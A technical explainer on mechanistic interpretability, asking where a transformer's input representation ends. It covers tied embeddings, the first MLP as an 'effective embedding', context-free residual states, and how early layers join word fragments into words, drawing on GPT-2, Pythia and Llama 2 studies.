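# Where the input representation ends when analyzing what a transformer computes

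## What a transformer receives and why the end of its input is in question

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. It looks up one vector for each fragment of the text, and the list of these vectors is the input to a stack of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, often treat the output of the first layer, or of the first several, as the input to the rest of the network and leave the computation before it unexplained. This choice affects what they can conclude, for instance about whether some part of the model copies a word or where the model stores a fact.

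### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, word fragments or symbols. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might cut into "un", "h" and "appiness". The cuts follow the statistics of text rather than the structure of the word, so none of the pieces is "happy", and "h" means almost nothing on its own.

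The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ columns. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023) has $d = 4{,}096$. The row for a token is its raw embedding. It doesn't depend on context, so the token "h" gets the same row in "unhappiness" as it does anywhere else. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position, so its formal input is the sum of two lookups. Llama 2 encodes position later, inside attention, so its formal input is just the raw embedding.

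### What the layers add

Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, and every layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Writing $r_i^{\ell}$ for the stream at position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$:

$$r_i^{\ell+1} = r_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}_i$$

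Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this view standard: at any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have written. (The model also rescales the vector before each block. The formulas here leave that out, as theirs do.)

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. The contribution of one head at position $i$ is

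$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, r_j W_{OV}$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ fix how much the head attends to each position $j$. The weights come from a second matrix, $W_{QK}$, which scores pairs of positions; a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The QK circuit therefore settles which tokens a head attends to, and the OV circuit settles what it writes once it does.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) describes the MLP as a two-layer network that the model applies to each position independently. Attention is therefore the only block that moves information between positions, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "unhappiness", the last fragment, "appiness", can receive information from "un" and "h" but can't send any back to them. If the model forms a single vector for the word, the earliest it can do so is at "appiness",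 in layer 0's attention.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with $d$ rows and $|V|$ columns, turns the final stream into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, apart from the final rescaling. One term, $W_E W_U$, goes directly from the embedding to the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers would have only this term, and could at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Since this term helps predict the next token, there is no reason to expect the unembedding to be the inverse of the embedding.

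### Tied embeddings

Many models tie their embeddings, using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding by setting $W_U = W_E^{\top}$. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended this for recurrent networks, where it saved parameters and improved predictions. GPT-2 also ties its embeddings. More recent models vary. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep separate matrices, while the Qwen3 family ties them up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied.

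When the input and output embeddings are tied, the straight path from one to the other becomes the symmetric matrix $W_E W_E^{\top}$. Rescaling aside, this path scores "Obama" after "Barack" exactly as high as "Barack" after "Obama", so some later part of the network must make the two scores differ.

The other reason is that training shapes the shared matrix mostly for its output role. Press and Wolf explained why in 2016. Each training step updates every row of the matrix through its use at the output, but only the current word's row through its use at the input. Lopardo and colleagues checked this in transformers by comparing a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B. After fitting the best linear map between the matrices, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The tied matrix had a similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's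 output matrix and 0.525 to its input matrix. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering, and boosting the input gradients during training reduced the bias. So the raw embedding in a tied model like GPT-2, which supplied much of the early evidence, is suited more to predicting tokens than to representing them, which is some reason to doubt that later layers work from it directly.

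### Where an explanation stops

An attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, reads a residual stream to which nine attention blocks and nine MLPs have already added their outputs. Anyone explaining the head has to say what is in that stream, and at some point has to stop and take a vector as given. That point is the input boundary, the last point in the network whose output an analyst treats as given input and does not explain. It could be the lookup in $W_E$, or the output of layer 0, 2, or 6.

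In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found three "Name Mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 that seemed to copy the right name to the end of the prompt. To test this, they took the residual stream at a name *after the first MLP*, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of samples for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test measures copying from layer 0's output, and feeding the raw embedding through the same matrices might give a different result.

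### Three kinds of boundary

The boundaries that analysts propose differ in depth, but more importantly they differ in how much text the vector at the boundary depends on.

At a one-token boundary, the vector is a function of the current token alone, $f(t_i)$. The raw embedding is one such vector. Some vectors deeper in the model also qualify if the analyst blocks attention to other tokens. One is the effective embedding, which is the first MLP's output computed this way. Another is the context-free residual state, where a token may attend only to itself and the start-of-text token. Any such boundary is equivalent to a table with one row per vocabulary item, so "appiness" has the same row whatever precedes it.

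With a word-level boundary, the input representation is a vector that is a function of all the tokens of one word or name. For "unhappiness", this vector is at the last token, "appiness", and equals $f(\text{un}, \text{h}, \text{appiness})$. This definition assumes detokenization, in which the model combines the tokens into one representation at the last token. The number of tokens varies from word to word, and the definition doesn't specify what the vectors at "un" and "h" contain.

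With a window boundary, the vector depends on the last $k$ tokens, $f(t_{i-k+1}, \dots, t_i)$, regardless of where words begin or end. If $k$ is 5, the vector at "appiness" may also reflect the two tokens before "unhappiness". Setting $k$ to 1 is the one-token case. As $k$ grows, $f$ soon becomes impractical to store as a table, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ sequences of three tokens.

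A word-level boundary is easily confused with a boundary based on a window of recent text. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind distinguished the two when studying how models recall facts. Their word-level hypothesis was that a multi-token embedding forms at the last token of a name, a vector from which attributes of the whole can be read linearly. They then proposed that early layers, roughly the first 10 to 20%, specialize in recent text generally. This second hypothesis is stronger because it covers every token, including those that don't end a known name, and because it excludes the possibility that early layers also do long-range work, such as detecting what language the text is in.

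### A claim about the model or a convenience

The architecture allows any of these choices. The residual vectors at all positions entering layer $\ell$ determine everything the model computes afterwards, so an analyst can start an explanation at any layer without making an error, though starting later leaves more unexplained. Used this way, a boundary is a convenience of description, and the analyst needs evidence that the account of the later components is right on the inputs it is meant to cover. Wang and colleagues used layer 0's output in roughly this way. They studied the attention heads and left a closer look at the MLPs for future work.

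A boundary can also be a claim that the vector at some depth depends only on the token, the word or the window. Whether that claim is true has little to do with the later components. Suppose someone puts a word-level boundary at the output of layer 4. The vector at "appiness" should then be nearly the same in "her unhappiness" and "economic unhappiness", and swapping one for the other should barely change what the model does next. If the vectors fail this test, the claim is in doubt, but the boundary can still be a convenient starting point for analysis. Conversely, a good explanation of layer 9 that starts from layer 4's output is no evidence that layer 4's output doesn't depend on the surrounding words.

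### Tools

*Activation patching* replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run to measure its causal effect. For example, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) runs Llama 2 7B on "poor", split into "po" and "or", and on "error", split into "err" and "or". It copies a single vector from the last position of the first run into the second, lets the second run finish, and checks whether a late hidden state now resembles that of "poor". A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it fully restored the word from the first run.

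*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) describes how patching one component at a time can miss interactions between components. Suppose component A feeds component B, and two numbers, $a$ and $b$, summarize their outputs. In the simplest case B responds to A linearly, $b = ma + c$. Patching A then produces only points on that line, and patching B leaves $a$ at its original value $a_0$. The term $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$ is zero at all of these points, so patching one component at a time can't show whether the term belongs in a theory of what the two do together, but patching both at once can. How much this matters varies. Kadu and colleagues tested one connection into a Name Mover head in GPT-2 small this way and found very little interaction. When they changed the upstream head, the effect of the Name Mover shifted by a median of 2.62%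 relative to its usual magnitude. They call that result exploratory, and it concerns one connection in one small model. A patch at a proposed boundary shows what the vector does when the rest of the network is left as it was, and a separate test is needed to show whether the effect holds when other parts change.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Setting the component's output to zero is a crude way to do this, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over similar sentences with unrelated names. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, warn that zeros and added noise can push a model into states it does not reach on real text.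 Blocking attention to obtain a one-token vector is also an ablation and carries the same risk.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a hidden state, such as whether the fragments so far make up a real word. High accuracy means that the information is present, but as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses, it does not mean that the model uses it.

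The *logit lens* reads a hidden state by finding the vocabulary vectors it most resembles. Usually this means applying the unembedding early, $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)\,W_U$, which gives a guess at the next token. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the current word, so they compared the hidden state with the input embeddings $W_E$ instead. The two methods are equivalent in a tied model but may differ in an untied one. Both can only return items in the vocabulary, which excludes words like "unhappiness".

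*Patchscopes* avoids this problem by inserting the hidden state into another prompt and having the model generate text from it. Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing X with the vector from the word's last fragment. If the model outputs "un", "h", "appiness", that single vector encoded the whole word. If it doesn't, the vector may not contain the word, or it may be in a form the model cannot use at that point in the prompt.

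### Counting layers

Papers number layers differently, which complicates questions about where something happens. Some count from 0 and others from 1, and the number can refer to the state before a layer or after it. Layer numbers here start at 0. Layer 0 is the first attention block together with the first MLP, "the output of layer 0" is the stream after both have written to it, and "the first six layers" are layers 0 to 5. Busigin and Pinter count the same way, so an effect they report at layer 1 occurs in the second layer.

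| Source | Number of the first layer | Name for the stream after one full layer |
|---|---|---|
| Busigin and Pinter | 0 | resid_post at layer 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | $x_1$, the input to layer 1 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | 1 | $x^1$, the output of layer 1 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | probably 1 | probably layer 1 |

The last row is an inference. Kaplan and colleagues report results up to layer 32 for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, so they cannot be counting from 0 to 31. They are most likely counting the layers the state has passed through, so their layer 5 would be the output of layer 4 here. Where a source's numbers need converting, the text also gives the original number.

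## Counting the first MLP as part of a token's embedding

The copying test on the Name Mover heads started from the residual stream after the first MLP rather than from the raw embedding. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) made a similar choice in studying another head of GPT-2 small, and gave reasons for it. They proposed treating the first MLP's output as the model's "effective embedding". This moves the input boundary one MLP deeper but keeps the input a function of a single token.

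### How to compute it

Take the token "appiness" and look up its row in the embedding matrix, $W_E[t]$. Normally the first attention block would now add information from "un" and "h", so leave that block out. Rescale the row as the model does before every MLP, run the first MLP on it, and keep the output:

$$e(t) = \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E[t])$$

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives a table with 50,257 rows and 768 columns for GPT-2 small, the same shape as $W_E$. Analysts usually call this table $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$ and can use it in place of $W_E$. For example, each row of the product $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)\,W_{OV}W_U$ shows what a head would add to the score of every possible next token if it attended to that row's token. Because the MLP is nonlinear, it can separate two tokens with similar raw embeddings in a way that no single matrix could.

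The definition leaves out GPT-2's position vector. It also leaves out the raw embedding $W_E[t]$, which in the real model stays in the residual stream alongside the MLP's output. Using $e(t)$ as the input therefore assumes that later layers don't depend directly on $W_E[t]$.

### Why a tied model would rewrite its input

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix $W_E$ to embed and unembed tokens, so the direct path from input to output gives the current token $t$ a next-token score of $W_E[t] \cdot W_E[t]$, the squared length of its own vector. Any other token $u$ gets $W_E[t] \cdot W_E[u]$, which is usually smaller. While the raw embedding stays in the residual stream, it therefore pushes the model to repeat the token it has just read, although text seldom repeats a token immediately. McDougall and colleagues point out that the push is weak for function words such as "of" and "the", whose vectors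 are shorter than average.

It would help such a model to write the token's identity in other directions early on, so that later layers could read it without also reading a prediction. The first MLP is well placed to do this.

A measurement by Lopardo and colleagues is consistent with this account. For each layer of the tied and untied OLMo-1B, they trained a "tuned lens", a linear map with an added constant that estimates the model's final prediction from the layer's state, and measured how far the estimate was from that prediction. At the input layer, the estimate was off by about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 bits for the untied model, even though the tied model's input and output share a space. The gap took several layers to narrow. They had only one training run of each version, and they caution that later layers may make up for the difference. The result also doesn't show which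 early component repairs the mismatch.

### What the circuit studies found

The first evidence that later layers read the token from the first MLP came from work on GPT-2 small in 2022 and 2023. Wang and colleagues scored the model on sentences like the one about Mary and John by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's, which gave an average of 3.56. They then mean-ablated the MLPs one at a time. Ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the score, so the model preferred the wrong name. Ablating any other single MLP made little difference. They had to ablate all eleven others at once to bring the score to −1.1, about as low as ablating the first one alone.

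The raw embeddings of the names were in the residual stream throughout, but they evidently weren't enough for the later heads. The knockout removed more than information about each token's identity, though. Two of the three heads that detect a repeated name in this circuit, heads 1 and 10, are in layer 0, so the first MLP can read their output and pass it on. Losing that information may account for some of the damage.

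*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favor endings above 32. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the "32" to the end of the sentence. To find out where these heads get it, the researchers changed the digits to "01" along one path through the network at a time. What the heads copied depended mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and on three layer-0 heads. The first MLP relied on none of the heads before it, so the researchers concluded that it depends mainly on the token embedding. On this task, then, the first MLP behaves much like $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$.

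Their full circuit, traced back to the tokens, put 71.5 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 81.7 for the whole model. This is good evidence for the path they describe, but that path runs through four MLPs, so one could as easily place the end of the input representation after layer 3 as after layer 0. Their diagrams also leave out the direct path from the token embedding, so they don't compare it with the first MLP.

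McDougall and colleagues provide a closer comparison in their study of head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), which lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict when the text already contains it. They asked why the head attends more to one name than to the other in the Mary and John sentences. The stream at a name is a sum of component outputs, so they could split the head's preference into each component's contribution. Among the components that had written to the stream at the names, the first MLP contributed the most, even though nine more layers had written to it since.

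### Deleting the raw embedding

If later layers read the token from the first MLP, the raw embedding should be expendable once that MLP has run. Ryan Greenblatt first noticed that it is, and McDougall and colleagues measured it. After layer 0, the stream in GPT-2 small is

$$r_i^{1} = W_E[t_i] + p_i + \mathrm{Attn}^0_i + \mathrm{MLP}^0_i$$

where $p_i$ is the position vector. They subtracted the first term and let the rest of the model run as usual. They did this on 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of web text that GPT-2 learned from, and averaged the loss over the first 1,024 positions of each. The mean loss went from 3.047 to 3.044.

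A drop of 0.003 means that the model gave the correct next token about 0.3% more probability, in relative terms. It is odd that removing part of a trained model improved it. One possible explanation is that the input and output matrices are tied, so the leftover raw vector still made the model more likely to repeat the current token, and training couldn't remove this effect without also changing the output matrix. The drop is too small to support much of a conclusion. The more useful finding is that the loss didn't rise, which means that the layers after layer 0 do not need the raw vector on average over ordinary web text. They could still need it for rare tokens or in unusual contexts, which an average can hide.

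The deletion experiment doesn't show that the stream after layer 0 is just a lookup of the current token, because it left layer 0's attention in place. The term $\mathrm{Attn}^0_i$ was still in the stream, and $\mathrm{MLP}^0_i$ is what the first MLP computes after attention has added to its input, which in general differs from $e(t_i)$. This difference can matter. At the second "John", the heads that detect repeated names write something that depends on the first "John", and a table with a single row for "John" can't contain that. A stricter test of the lookup claim would replace all of $r_i^1$ with a row from a table and measure the loss.

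### The context-free residual state

The effective embedding stops after the first MLP, but every later MLP can also change a token's vector without information from other tokens. To include these changes, McDougall and colleagues ran the model with every attention weight set to zero except those on the current token and the start-of-text token. They then read the residual stream just before the head they were studying. They call the result the context-free residual state.

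The context-free state extends the one-token boundary to any depth, with a separate table for each layer. It is a full residual stream, including the raw embedding and everything the restricted heads and MLPs have added, whereas the effective embedding is the output of a single MLP.

| Vector | What attention may read | What the vector contains | Depends on other words in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
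| Effective embedding | Nothing (layer 0's attention is left out) | The first MLP's output | No |
| Stream after layer 0 with $W_E$ deleted | All tokens so far | Position vector, layer 0's attention output and the first MLP's output | Yes |
| Context-free residual state at layer $\ell$ | The token itself and the start-of-text token | The embedding and everything that layers before $\ell$ add | No |

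In GPT-2, the context-free state can also vary with the token's position. An analyst can keep the position fixed by feeding the model only two tokens, the start-of-text token followed by the token of interest.

### Testing both vectors on a real head

Judging by its weights alone, L10H7 appears to work on effective embeddings. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues built a query from the token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token, and a key from its effective embedding. For 95.72% of tokens, the token's own key scored highest. The match was much weaker when they built the queries from effective embeddings too, so the head isn't just pairing similar vectors.

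They then checked whether this picture holds on real text. They took the 5% of predictions on which the head helped most and picked the two tokens in each context that it attended to most, ignoring the start-of-text token. At those tokens they replaced the head's key input $x$ with the part of it that lies along the effective embedding,

$$x' = \frac{x \cdot e(t)}{\lVert e(t) \rVert^2}\, e(t)$$

and recomputed the attention. The head had paid these tokens an average attention of 0.21. The median change was −0.09, and for a quarter of the tokens the loss was 0.19 or more. They concluded that the effective embedding does not faithfully capture the head's attention. With the context-free state at layer 10 in place of $e(t)$, the median change shrank to −0.06.

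Some of what the effective embedding misses is still information about the token alone, which layers 1 to 9 have added or moved to new directions. But much of the loss remains even with the best one-token vector tested. By layer 10, the stream at a word reflects the words before it, and the head seems to use this context, which probably explains part of the remaining loss. Another part may come from the design of the test. The tokens were chosen because the head attended to them strongly, so almost any change to the key would tend to lower the attention.

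A key can rank first among isolated tokens and still get too little attention in the test on real text, where it competes with keys that carry context. The effective embedding is therefore a good input for identifying which token L10H7 preferentially attends to, but a poor one for predicting how strongly the head will attend to that token in a given sentence.

### Models with untied embeddings

The argument from tying doesn't apply to a model with separate matrices, which can learn a raw embedding that makes sensible predictions from the start. Such a model may still have other reasons to rewrite the embedding. Lopardo and colleagues found that the input matrix of the untied OLMo-1B changed little early in training. After 20,000 steps, its rows still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output matrix. Vectors like these distinguish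 tokens but may contain little other information about them. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that raw embeddings cluster by typography in both tied and untied models. If the raw embedding mainly identifies the token rather than describing it, the first layers need to add that description in either kind of model.

This is still only a reason to expect an effect. McDougall and colleagues measured the deletion on GPT-2 small. Their weight-based analysis also identified two of the three heads in GPT-2 medium that most reduce the prediction of the correct name, but that model also has tied embedding and unembedding weights. They found weaker versions of heads like L10H7 in the Pythia models, which are untied, but they identified these by their behavior on prompts, which doesn't test what input the heads use.

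Better evidence on untied models comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, in the hope that each dictionary entry, or feature, stands for something recognizable. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35 to 45% of the features in a widely used set for GPT-2 small mainly reproduce common single tokens. They therefore gave the SAE a table with one vector per token, so that the features only had to account for the rest:

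$$\hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(a) + b + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $a$ is the state to rebuild and $f(a)$ the few active features. The table starts with the model's states on two-token texts, which are context-free residual states, and training then adjusts it.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the SAE with a table rebuilt the state as well as the ordinary SAE with about 25% fewer active features, and the table helped at every layer tested, from 5 to 11. Fewer than 5% of the remaining features responded to any single token on its own. In Pythia 1.4B, which is untied, replacing the real state with the rebuilt one raised the model's loss. The table cut this increase from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% at layer 16, and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The Pythia SAEs had little training, and a table can double an SAE's memory, so a fairer comparison might give the ordinary SAE more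 features. Even so, the gain is large enough to suggest that the current token accounts for a good part of the state deep inside an untied model. The proportional gain shrinks with depth, as one would expect if the state gradually depends more on context.

Dooms and Wilhelm also checked which token's context-free state lies closest to the real state at the end of a prompt. In every model and layer they examined, it was the actual last token's state more than 20% of the time, ignoring capitals and spaces. That held even for Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 tokens. A token picked at random would almost never match. But a figure of 20% still allows for many prompts where another token's state is closer, which would be strange if the real state were mostly a lookup.

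The table can therefore be a good baseline without marking where the input representation ends. It improves the reconstruction because the token predicts much of the state, and the features are meant to supply what the token doesn't predict. The problem the table addresses also persists. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes two more recent kinds of SAE as still learning to reproduce individual token states and favoring surface features.

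### Building the lookup into the model

Some recent designs make the one-token property true by construction. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, trained models at Apple in which every MLP, at every depth, reads only the raw embedding $X_0$, while attention reads the stream $X_L$ as usual:

$$X_{L+1} = X_L + \mathrm{Attn}(X_L) + \mathrm{MLP}_L(X_0)$$

In such a model, the first MLP's output is exactly the effective embedding, and each later MLP has its own table. After training, the tables can be kept in storage, and the MLPs don't need to run again.

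Removing context from every MLP makes the model's predictions worse. With 737 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens, the model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 22.1 on web text, against 19.7 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The gap narrowed with more training. At about a billion parameters, a hybrid in which three eighths of the MLP parameters took the residual stream as input came close to the ordinary model. So a large share of the MLP parameters can be useful without any context.

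The overall drop in performance is weak evidence about the first MLP, because the design changes every MLP at once. Jaiswal and colleagues got more informative results by removing one MLP at a time. In their design, the early MLPs mattered most, and importance fell markedly after the first few layers. In the ordinary transformer, the MLPs at both ends mattered more than those in the middle. So when MLPs can only look up the current token, the model gets most of their benefit near the start. This is consistent with the idea that token-level processing belongs in the early layers, although a model trained under this restriction may distribute processing across layers differently from one trained without it.

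*TIDE* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that ordinary MLPs can have trouble distinguishing different tokens in identical contexts because the stream they read is full of context. To address this, it injects a context-free vector for the token's identity directly into the network. Other designs do something similar with tables for short phrases. The concern doesn't contradict the deletion result in GPT-2 small, where the first MLP's version of the token was still in the stream after the raw one was gone. But if the concern is justified, an analyst can't assume that a token's identity written in layer 0 stays equally easy to read at every later depth.

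## How early layers join word fragments into words

The embedding table has no row for "unhappiness", which the tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". To build a vector for the whole word, the model has to move information from the first two fragments to the position of the last one and combine it there. This process is called detokenization. If it finishes early and reliably, an analyst has good reason to treat words rather than tokens as the input to the rest of the network.

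### Neurons that respond to split words

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, credit the term "detokenization" to Nelson Elhage and others, who in 2022 examined individual neurons (the hidden units of an MLP) in language models they had trained. Some neurons in the early layers responded to words the tokenizer had split, such as "Libertarian" ("Libert" and "arian"). Elhage's group suggested that early layers map such sequences to a representation of the word's meaning.

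In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in the Pythia models. They chose 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they searched for neurons that fired when the two words appeared together but not when either word was paired with a different one. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much larger sample of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

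Several neurons of this kind can together identify a phrase, though one alone doesn't. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons from the same layer. Each neuron also fired for other phrases, but these differed between neurons, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. This lets a layer represent far more phrases than it has neurons. It works because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, so phrases that share a neuron never occur there together.

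The examples from Pythia 1B come from layers 1 to 3. They could not come from layer 0, because attention and the MLP in each Pythia layer both read the layer's input, so the first MLP does not receive the first attention block's output. The first MLP's output therefore depends only on the current token and is exactly the effective embedding, whatever the text. Layer 1 has the first MLP that can combine information from different fragments.

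### What the first layer's weights contain

To find neurons like these, researchers have to choose some text and run the model on it. Kamoda and colleagues asked how much they could learn from the weights of GPT-2 small alone. They studied layer 0's attention, where the input is simple enough to multiply out exactly. Write $w_i$ for the raw embedding of the token at position $i$, $p_i$ for the position vector, and $\sigma_i$ for the number by which the model rescales their sum. The score that a head at position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is then a sum of six terms:

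$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_i W_{QK} w_j^{\top} + p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top} + p_i W_{QK} w_j^{\top} + w_i W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, w_j^{\top} + b\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ includes the fixed parts of the rescaling, and $b$ is a vector derived from the head's query bias. The term with $w_i$ and $w_j$ measures how strongly one token attends to another, regardless of their positions. The term with $p_i$ and $p_j$ does the same for positions, and two more terms mix tokens with positions. The terms with $b$ don't involve the current token, so they raise or lower attention to an earlier token or position whatever the current token is.

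The token-to-token term contains much information about words. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its highest score among all 50,257 tokens to "sap", as in "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top five include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". To check this across the vocabulary, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with counts of token pairs in OpenWebText, using AUROC, a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 reached 0.88 and heads 11 and 6 about 0.8. Head 1 reached only 0.40 because it gives high scores to copies of the current token, and a token such as "iens" rarely follows itself.

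A head that joins fragments also has to favor nearby tokens, since a "sap" 300 tokens back is probably part of another word. GPT-2 learned to do this, as its architecture has no built-in bias toward nearby tokens. The term with $b$ and $p_j$ rises steadily toward later positions, and the term with $p_i$ and $p_j$ rises and falls in waves but is also high for nearby tokens. Together they concentrate attention on the last few tokens. On real text, head 7's attention roughly matched the pattern predicted from the weights.

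These weights show which tokens a head tends to attend to, but not what it writes or what the MLP does with that output. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a single-token word needs no joining, so something must switch off the preference for nearby tokens, and they leave that mechanism to future work. The layer also does more than join fragments. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used the same layer's weights and a single sample text to find hundreds of neurons that respond to broad properties of the surrounding text.

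### Measuring whether a word has come together

Busigin and Pinter (June 2026) give the most detailed account of the mechanism. They took words that a model's tokenizer keeps whole and split them by hand. "Table" is normally one token, but it can also be input as "ta" and "ble". The whole-word run is the reference for the split run.

They call their measure canonicity. In Llama 2 7B, it compares the residual stream after layer 30, the second to last, in the two runs:

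$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(r_{\text{last fragment}},\; r_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

They read the stream there because the final layer reshapes it to predict the next token. Canonicity matches the model's behavior fairly well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

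A model can fail to join the fragments of a word. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model made almost the same predictions as for the whole word. But when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it took the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

### Attention brings the first fragment and the MLP uses it

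Whether a split succeeds depends on both fragments. To separate their effects, Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one that shares one of its fragments.

In one set of word pairs, both words end in the same fragment. For example, Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or" (canonicity 0.91) but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). The last position starts out identical in both runs, so any difference there must come from what attention brings from the first fragment.

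In the other set, the words share their first fragment. The model reconstructs "folder" well from "fo" and "lder" (0.94) and "food" badly from "fo" and "od" (0.51). Attention reads from the same first fragment in both cases, so the outcome depends mainly on how the model processes the last fragment.

For more than 6,000 pairs of each type, they replaced one component's output at the last position in the failed run with its output from the successful run, then measured how much of the gap to the successful run's word this closed.

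| Pair | What differs | Gap closed by layer 1's attention output | Gap closed by the best single MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "poor" and "error" | First fragment | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |
| "folder" and "food" | Last fragment | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

No component before layer 1 had any effect in pairs like "poor" and "error". Layer 0's attention could have moved information about the first fragment to later positions, but in this model it evidently doesn't do so in a form that affects later layers.

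Further checks supported the result for attention. Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is nothing to join, using a measure that works for both cases. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words. Without a patch, the top prediction for failed splits matched that for the successful run's whole word 3.5% of the time. The attention patch raised this to 27.6%, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

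The evidence that layer 1's MLP does the joining is less direct. The last fragments of "folder" and "food" differ, so the MLP's output carries information about "lder" itself as well as any combination of "fo" and "lder". Patching that output could therefore help just by supplying the right last fragment, which later layers would then join to "fo". The MLP clearly matters, though, because setting its output at the last position to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing layer 0's MLP lowered canonicity by a similar amount, as expected if that MLP rewrites each token for later use. From layer 4 on, removing an MLP had almost no effect.

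Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the effect of that layer's attention. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three at once closed 39%, well above the 24% sum of the separate effects. Kadu and colleagues warned about this sort of interaction. Nearly all of the effect came from the values the heads read at the first fragment. Changing only where the heads attended made almost no difference, so the information that distinguishes "po" from "err" passes through the OV circuit.

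The heads' output is still far from a finished word. Its average cosine similarity to the whole word's embedding was 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.016, so 0.053 is a real but slight tendency. Busigin and Pinter describe it as a nudge toward the word, which the MLP then combines with the last fragment.

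### Longer words

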